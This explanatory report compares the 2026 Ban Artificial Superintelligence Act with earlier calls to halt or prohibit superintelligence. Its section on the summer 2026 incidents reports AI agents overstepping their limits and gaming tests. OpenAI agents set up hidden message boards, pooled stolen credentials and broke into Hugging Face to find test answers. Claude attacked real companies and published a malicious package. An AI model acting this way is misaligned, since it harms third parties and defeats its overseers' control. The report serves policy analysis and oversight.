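# The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act compared with earlier calls to prohibit superintelligence

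## What is superintelligence, and why was a bill to ban it introduced in 2026?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the United States Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill has not become law.

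Since March 2023, years before the bill was introduced, scientists, campaigners and a few legislators have called for some form of halt to AI that might surpass human abilities. Most of them did so in open letters or published plans, which carry no criminal penalties.

### The vocabulary

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A single system would qualify if it were better at biology than the best biologists, better at law than the best lawyers, and so on across the professions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes Sanders's shorter definition, "an artificial mind smarter than any human".

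Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly equals human ability across most cognitive tasks. It is a lower bar than superintelligence because it need not exceed human ability. An example would be one system that could do the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a paralegal about as well as they do. People disagree about whether AGI exists yet. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described both AGI and superintelligence as theoretical. Three weeks earlier, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had said that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

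The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters for the Act because its sponsors have described its scope in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI. The bill of 23 September covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability, which on its face excludes AGI. Both versions also cover any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

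A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. GPT-4, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, was one in March 2023, and Astra was one in September 2026. Because the models that qualify change as the technology improves, laws often rely on a measurable quantity instead, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to perform that many.

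Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. For example, a model might design a better training method, which its developer uses to train a successor that finds the next improvement in half the time. Researchers also talk about automating AI research and development, the subject of *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

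Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what a system will pursue. The worry behind all the proposals to stop superintelligence is that a system more capable than its developers could pursue something they did not intend, and that they may be unable to correct it or switch it off. In an earlier opinion article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders wrote of a "very real fear" that such an AI "could replace humans in controlling the planet".

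### The incidents of summer 2026

Until the middle of 2026, that worry rested mostly on argument and laboratory experiments. Then, from July to September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems. DW describes an AI agent as software that acts on its own to reach a goal, taking real steps in the world. All these agents were taking cybersecurity tests. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, a model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Both companies ran the tests without the full safeguards of their released products to measure what the models could do.

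OpenAI's case is the most serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. During training runs in May and June, agents began leaving notes for each other in a shared service for installing software, and found that it could also pass their requests to the internet. When staff rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, they wiped the notes without knowing what they had been for. By 8 July, agents stuck on a difficult test named ExploitGym had set up a new message board. Over the next few days, they pooled credentials they had found online and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never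 meant to release did most of this.

The company traced the behaviour partly to reward hacking, which means earning a score in a way the designers did not intend, and partly to agents that almost never gave up. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The break-in did not help, because most of the agents already had the flag. They had read the test's public code and expected a stricter grader than the one OpenAI was using. Some agents declined to take part, and one stopped over the question of permission but carried on after another posted "GO".

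Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, staff connected it to the intrusion the next day, and the company went public on 21 July. OpenAI had had earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The evidence about the warnings staff missed before that week comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

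The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, dated 30 July 2026, describes three incidents the company found among 141,006 test runs. The prompts told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did not need to break out because a misconfiguration in a testing partner's environment had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the third, Claude broke into a company, concluded that the company was real, and stopped. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to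 an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in how the model was disposed to act.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and revised its July explanation, which it said had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had re-run the PyPI case from various points in the transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now described "biased reasoning", a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, and "recklessness". It found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. The four incidents do not include a separate case reported on 4 August by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which said Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a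 test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

Meta disclosed much less. On 5 August it confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error, like Anthropic's. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised a full retrospective. Two days after that, an NPR reporter said on the Milwaukee station WUWM (2026) that Meta would not give further details. Senators had already sent the company a letter, dated 7 August and published by the office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026), calling for federal testing standards and containment requirements before "a more consequential incident".

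### How the sponsors told it

Sanders and Casar based their case for the Act on these events. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanging tens of thousands of secret messages, which the company took nearly two weeks to notice. It named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies whose AI had escaped human control. It also cited the recent use of AI to create new viruses as a sign that AI could help make bioweapons.

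The sponsors' account of OpenAI fits the company's own, though they describe the delay rather mildly. "Nearly two weeks" is about right for the period from 8 July, when the second message board appeared, to 20 July. The delay was closer to eight weeks when counted from the day in late May when an OpenAI team first saw something odd.

The word "escaped" describes what happened at the other two companies less accurately, because people had left the connection open and, in Anthropic's tests, the models had been told to attack. In a reassessment published six days after the sponsors' announcement, Anthropic shifted some of the blame from the set-up to the model, but maintained that Claude was always trying to solve the exercise it had been given.

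Sanders and Casar also overstated one point. They accused all three companies of taking no "meaningful steps" to honour promises made in earlier years to stop or pause development if safety fell behind. But a week before the announcement, OpenAI had reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. A sceptic could fairly reply that OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement.

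The companies' reports do not describe a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents got in one another's way and spent days on a break-in that could not raise their score. The incidents are evidence that developers can lose track of systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Justifying a permanent ban takes further argument, and other members of Congress proposed a milder measure. Also on 3 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

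The summer's events explain the bill's timing better than its aim. In August, Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he complained that the companies left most of his questions unanswered. Sanders had wanted a slowdown for longer. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of new data centres. Their announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quoted the 2023 pause letter in support.

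### From letter to law

Nobody has to obey an open letter. A bill is worded as a law, but it also has no legal force until it has passed every stage. It then binds everyone it covers, and courts can punish those who break it.

A member of Congress introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee. On 25 March 2026, for example, the Senate read the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) twice, which is a formality, and sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. A committee can hold hearings, rewrite a bill and vote to send it on. It can also take no action, which is how most bills end. If the committee sends the bill on, the full chamber votes. In the Senate, opponents can usually block that vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. The other chamber must then pass the same text before the president signs or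 vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

Each Congress lasts two years, and its unfinished bills lapse when it ends. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so if the Act has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a Senate bill better known as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, went to the same committee in December 2024 and lapsed when that Congress ended a couple of weeks later.

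On 3 September the Act had not reached even the first of these stages. Common Dreams reported that day that Sanders and Casar had introduced it, but they called it "forthcoming" in their own announcement, and only the one-page summary was public.

### Chronology

The proposals below range from a six-month pause to a permanent ban, and a few call only for testing or reviewing advanced AI. Two are detailed plans from outside government, one by ControlAI, a campaign group in London, and the other by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. ControlAI was also involved in the British attempt at a ban, which the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, and has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

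| Date | Proposal | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The 2023 pause letter | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| October 2024 | ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path* | Prevent superintelligence for 20 years |
| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | A federal office to review AI safety |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Compulsory federal testing of advanced AI |
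| October 2025 | The 2025 Statement | A conditional prohibition of superintelligence |
| November 2025 | MIRI's draft international agreement | A treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence |
| March 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | No new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards |
| September 2026 | UK lawmakers' proposal | A ban on developing superintelligent AI in the UK |
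| 3 September 2026 | Stop Rogue AI Act | Voluntary guidelines for using AI agents |
| 3 September 2026 | The Act, as a one-page summary | A ban on AI that matches or exceeds human ability, and a pause |
| 23 September 2026 | The Act, as a full bill (S. 5493) | A ban on AI that exceeds human ability, and a pause |

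## What did the open letters of 2023 and 2025 ask for?

The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Statement both came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its president, Max Tegmark, is an AI researcher and professor at MIT. The letter called for a short stop, starting immediately, at a level of AI that one company had just reached. The Statement has no start date and concerns a kind of system that nobody had built.

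### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

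Companies could keep selling their existing models, and most AI research could continue. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on many reforms, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. One question in the letter is whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace people, though the word "superintelligence" appears only in the list of references, as a book title.

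The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" compares systems with one company's product, and the signatories gave no unit for measuring power. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested training compute as a good proxy and said that a pause could apply above "some threshold", but gave no number. The signatories also did not explain how anyone would verify that a laboratory had stopped, as Fortune (2023) pointed out in its report on the letter.

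The institute chose six months partly for tactical reasons, arguing that this was too short for other countries to catch up. It conceded that the reforms on its list would "undoubtedly take longer", so the pause might end well before they were finished. The letter contains no test for deciding whether to extend the pause. One sentence points towards such a test, because the signatories wanted nobody to develop powerful AI without well-founded confidence that it would do good and that its dangers could be managed. The institute made a condition of this kind the centre of its 2025 Statement.

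More than 1,100 people had signed when the press first reported the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before its planned release, and pranksters or people with worse motives added the names of people who had never signed. Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw it when the institute invited them to sign.

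### Six months later

No pause followed. Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to one (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member, told an interviewer that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed a call for a pause while trying to speed up his own effort (Fortune, 2023). By then Musk had said that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to it (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*).

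Governments did not impose a moratorium either. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute listed Senate hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, wrote that "no new laws have passed" in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

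Tegmark still called the letter an overwhelming success. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He had wanted to make it respectable to discuss slowing down, when researchers were keeping quiet about their worries for fear of sounding like Luddites. The institute's FAQ had expressed a similar aim in the week of the launch, hoping that the letter would "help channel the political will" for slower reforms. This suggests that his explanation was not just an excuse after the fact, although the letter plainly demands an immediate pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the organisers had failed to win a moratorium but had started a debate that deepened public unease about AI.

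### A warning without a rule

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, asked for much less, with no call for anyone to stop anything. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority" and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

That made it easy to sign, even for the people building the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the sentence was very good and that he regretted welcoming the pause letter, which came out two months before it. In his view, opponents had spent years using the pause letter to attack anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause in 2023.

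### The 2025 Statement

The institute released the 2025 Statement on 22 October. Its operative part is again a single sentence, but this one contains a rule: "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories want the prohibition to stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

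In a short paragraph of context before the sentence, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and notes that many leading AI companies aim to build it within a decade. The signatories welcome "innovative AI tools" and do not want to stop them. The statement lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction.

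The press release for the launch, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks rather than the Statement's "essentially all". The difference could be large. A system that surpassed every human at mathematics, law and programming but could not run a business over several years might meet the press release's definition but not the Statement's.

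More than 800 public figures and experts had signed the 2025 letter by its launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Anyone could then sign online, and the Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 signatures by that evening. The total had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. When the total was 71,390, about 5,000 of the names came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In August 2026 the institute's website showed 134,015 signatures.

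The early signatories were an odd mixture. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI scientists, signed alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The signatories also included five Nobel laureates, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, a papal adviser on AI, Democratic Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

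The chief executives who had signed the 2023 extinction statement did not sign the 2025 letter. Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025) that he had invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies and that none accepted. He thought this useful because the extinction statement had attracted both people who want to stop the race to superintelligence and people who want their own company or country to win it safely, and the 2025 letter separated them. According to Tegmark, an employee at one top company said that only fear for his career kept him from signing.

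### What the public said

The institute published a poll with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Few people have a settled opinion about superintelligence, so respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build it, that its supporters expected "enormous benefits" and that its critics warned of "extreme risks".

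When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 64% of respondents chose one of the two most cautious answers. 30% of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% gave ambiguous answers, and 16% wanted development to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% gave one of the two cautious answers, compared with 49% of those who scored badly.

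The poll supports the institute's main claim that most Americans do not want superhuman AI built under current conditions, but it does not show that they want the Statement's prohibition in particular. The question was about how development should proceed, and respondents did not have to consider a legal ban or its enforcement. In a separate question, people could support more than one of several general approaches to advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. The institute left out of its summary that regulating AI "like software" was also more popular than the pause.

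Tegmark went further than the data when he said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." The figure appears to be everyone except the 5% who want development as fast as possible. It therefore includes about 11% who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business, as well as everyone who was ambiguous or unsure. The lower figure of 64% is the better one to use.

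### Why the Statement was so short

The institute deliberately kept the statement short, writing that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when people believe it and know that others believe it too. A scientist or senator who privately favours a ban may keep quiet if it looks like a fringe opinion, and a long list of respectable signatories makes it safer to speak. The Center for AI Safety had given the same reason for its one-sentence statement in 2023.

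Tegmark also argued that people agree on a ban first and settle its definitions later. People agreed that there should be some ban on child pornography, he said, before experts and legislators worked out who counts as a child and what counts as pornography. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate about the Statement, he said the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature".

The analogy is right about the order of events but somewhat too favourable to the Statement. Legislators who argued about whether childhood ends at 16 or 18 had existing cases to look at, whereas nobody had yet seen a superintelligence, and people who signed the same sentence could be picturing quite different machines. Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate, had made a related point in an earlier exchange, replying to the same comparison that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

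### What the critics found missing

Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He called the ideas of a ban and of superintelligence "quite nebulous". He argued that a ban would need a statute defining what it prohibits, and that any workable definition would cover systems people would want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasoned about law and wrote code better than anyone alive, and sped up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous.

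A commenter on Tegmark's post, apparently an OpenAI employee, similarly complained that nobody has agreed on what counts as "development" of superintelligence as opposed to AI in general. The commenter feared that a prohibition would drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety.

Tegmark answered in the debate that the law need not define superintelligence. It could work like the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which make companies show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms instead of listing forbidden side effects. Before releasing a system, an AI company would have to convince independent experts that the system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrow the US government.

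Ball said that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime, which was a different proposal, and Tegmark agreed that he had taken the idea from how governments treat other technologies. The change fills some of the gaps, since a regulator would decide whether a system was safe and the company would carry the burden of proof. But it largely drops the Statement's two conditions, because a panel's approval is not a broad scientific consensus and the public would have no separate say. Ball also doubted that such a regulator would limit itself to preventing catastrophes, because professions and industries that stood to lose from AI would press it to block useful systems that threatened jobs.

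Much of this dispute depends on how likely each man thinks disaster is. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of humans losing control at over 90% if nothing like an FDA for AI existed. Someone who accepts Tegmark's estimate would tolerate almost any regulator, however clumsy, while Ball's estimate gives little reason to.

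#### Who would study it, and who would enforce the ban?

Ball's sharpest objection concerned the safety condition. He argued that researchers can establish that a superintelligence is safe only by building it, or large parts of it, and testing it somewhere secure. In his view, a prohibition would allow only an officially approved group to do that, perhaps a cartel of governments, and the group would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball told the signatories that he would have kept silent if they had simply written "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed that the conditions were a compromise to please people like Ball.

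Tegmark had faced a version of the objection two years earlier, when Albergotti asked whether testing a dangerous AI would come too late, because somebody must already have made it. Tegmark pointed to biosafety laboratories, where scientists study deadly viruses under close government supervision. That is a fair model for testing, but it also supports much of Ball's point, because some supervised group would be allowed to build what everyone else may not.

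The Statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or what would happen in countries that refused to join. Ball doubted that governments would ever cooperate closely enough. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the omission, arguing that people can say what they value before they have a mechanism for achieving it. He also asked why the arrangement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Kokotajlo agreed that the text was not a detailed policy proposal and that "much work remains to be done". ControlAI and MIRI had already started that work, and their plans cover enforcement at length.

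Mowshowitz pointed out that the loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own expectations a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time. This argument holds only if both sides mean the same thing by superintelligence. The system Ball imagined for 2030 might count as superintelligence, and he wanted it built.

#### Can the conditions ever be met?

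The Statement does not specify who would declare that a scientific consensus exists, or how large a majority makes buy-in "strong". The institute hinted at how it would judge public support when it cited its own poll as proof that superintelligence "sorely lacks" it. Another commenter on Tegmark's post, who had signed the extinction statement, would happily have signed the new one without the condition of public buy-in. He conceded that the condition did not strictly require a vote, but thought a vote or poll was the most likely way to settle it, and cited Brexit as a warning. He said many good things, including free speech and free markets, might never have survived such a test. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, took the opposite view, saying that the institute had asked humanity whether the companies' plans were acceptable because the companies never had.

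DebateUS' *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, includes the blunter argument that the Statement is a disguised permanent ban because neither condition can be cleanly met. But Russell, who signed the Statement, said at its launch that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The two readings differ in practice only if somebody can one day show that a superintelligence is safe, and Tegmark wrote that whether this is possible was controversial. The signatories disagree about whether they would want one even then. Bengio spoke of advancing "safely" towards superintelligence once scientists know how to design AI that cannot harm people. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry thought that by definition nobody could understand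 or control them. They could all sign the same sentence because it leaves open whether the prohibition should ever end. Sanders and Casar had to decide this in their bill, and they chose a permanent ban.

### The three texts compared

| | The 2023 pause letter | The May 2023 statement | The 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addressee** | All AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories do not stop | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
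| **Object** | Training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The risk of extinction from AI, as a global priority | Developing superintelligence |
| **Duration** | At least six months, starting immediately | No stop requested | Indefinite, with no start date |
| **Exit condition** | None stated, though laboratories and experts were to use the time to write safety protocols | None needed | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |

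## How had researchers and campaigners proposed to enforce a ban?

A ban on superintelligence fails if regulators can act only once a system is visibly superintelligent, so a workable rule has to cover something inspectors can check while the system is still harmless. Five proposals published between March 2024 and November 2025 suggested such rules. Two international groups of scientists and public figures listed things no AI should be able or allowed to do. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, and researchers at MIRI each proposed limits on computing power. ControlAI proposed several bans together with a licensing scheme.

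### Lists of forbidden abilities

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, Bengio among them, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They agreed on five "red lines", which they published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication and improvement.** An AI system should be unable to copy itself, or make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and help. Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts as well.
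- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

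The line on deception helps regulators enforce the others, because tests for dangerous abilities reveal little if a system can hide them. The line on self-improvement is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory whose staff approved and assisted each round of AI-driven research would arguably stay within it, however fast the research went.

To detect violations, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, but they gave no figures. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, by testing or even by mathematical proof. National regulators would enforce the rules, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued later in 2024, repeated that developers must make this case to their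 own country's authorities. Neither text has an end date. Senior Chinese officials met the scientists on the second day in Beijing and were enthusiastic about the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

A developer might use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one built on an "inability argument", the claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer splits that claim into separate red lines and offers evidence for each. The paper presents the sketch only as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

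Companies have adopted a voluntary version of this. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), 16 AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several have since published frameworks in which certain abilities trigger extra security or a pause in deployment. The companies choose their own thresholds and decide whether a model has reached them.

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. It aims to turn such promises into an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Senior people at the leading laboratories were evidently more willing to sign this than the 2025 Statement.

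One reason may be that the campaign endorses no particular red line. It offers examples and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some examples would prohibit certain uses of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others would prohibit building certain systems, such as AI that can replicate without human authorisation or that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it. Governments would write the agreed lines into national law, license advanced systems and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check compliance. The organisers mean the lines to hold "under any circumstances", so the lines have no expiry date.

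The campaign's examples of red lines do not include superintelligence. When a reader objected that it should be the most important one, the campaign answered that the red line on self-improvement would cover its precursors. That is reasonable if self-improvement is the only likely route to superintelligence, but it does not cover a laboratory that gets there through human research and larger training runs.

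Agreement has been much easier on topics than on rules. Participants in the campaign's workshops repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk, from biological weapons to children's safety. But 76 experts at a related conference did not fully agree on the specific limits they discussed, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Existing law is also a poor starting point. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the rules in the jurisdictions it covers are poorly suited to a debate about capabilities, in which developers must prove before release that a model has no dangerous capabilities.

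### ControlAI's bans and licences

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan assumes the risk of extinction and proposes measures intended to solve the problem for at least 20 years. Its first phase, Phase 0, contains the prohibitions. Later phases would create stable international institutions and then develop the science needed to build powerful AI under human control.

ControlAI proposed banning superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, and AI that can break out of the environment it runs in. The last two bans make sense because a laboratory could reach superintelligence without intending to. Preventing AI systems from improving AI keeps progress at a pace that people can follow, and operators can still switch off a system that cannot escape. Developers of other advanced systems would need a licence.

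*The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's later campaign to get these policies into national law, would let companies run an AI only after showing that it would avoid the forbidden capabilities. Running any advanced system without an accepted demonstration would be a violation, so a regulator would not have to catch a company with a dangerous system. ControlAI has also drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

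The incidents of summer 2026 show how hard that demonstration could be. Before OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, its engineers might have certified in good faith that escape was impossible. The incident with Anthropic's Claude raises a different problem. People had left its internet connection open by mistake, so Claude did not need to break out, and a ban on systems able to break out would not clearly apply to it.

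### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to inspect than a model's abilities. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity and which only a few companies can make. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to base a ban on computing power, which it openly used as a proxy for what a model can do. Signatory states would prohibit training above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ operations. For training between a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ operations and that limit, developers would have to follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security.

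#### Aguirre's caps and liability

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposed much higher limits. Aguirre targets systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and would let developers keep building "Tool AI" that lacks the full combination. In his example, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The training cap is ten times the level at which Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report a model. The speed cap is roughly the combined peak output of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard processor for AI work.

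The US government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap, and then require licences. An international agency would later take over and could lower or raise the caps. *Keep the Future Human* also describes chips that would enforce some of the rules automatically. With metering, a chip performs a set amount of work and then needs new permission to continue, so a regulator could shut a model down by withholding permission. With attested training, the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used to train a model.

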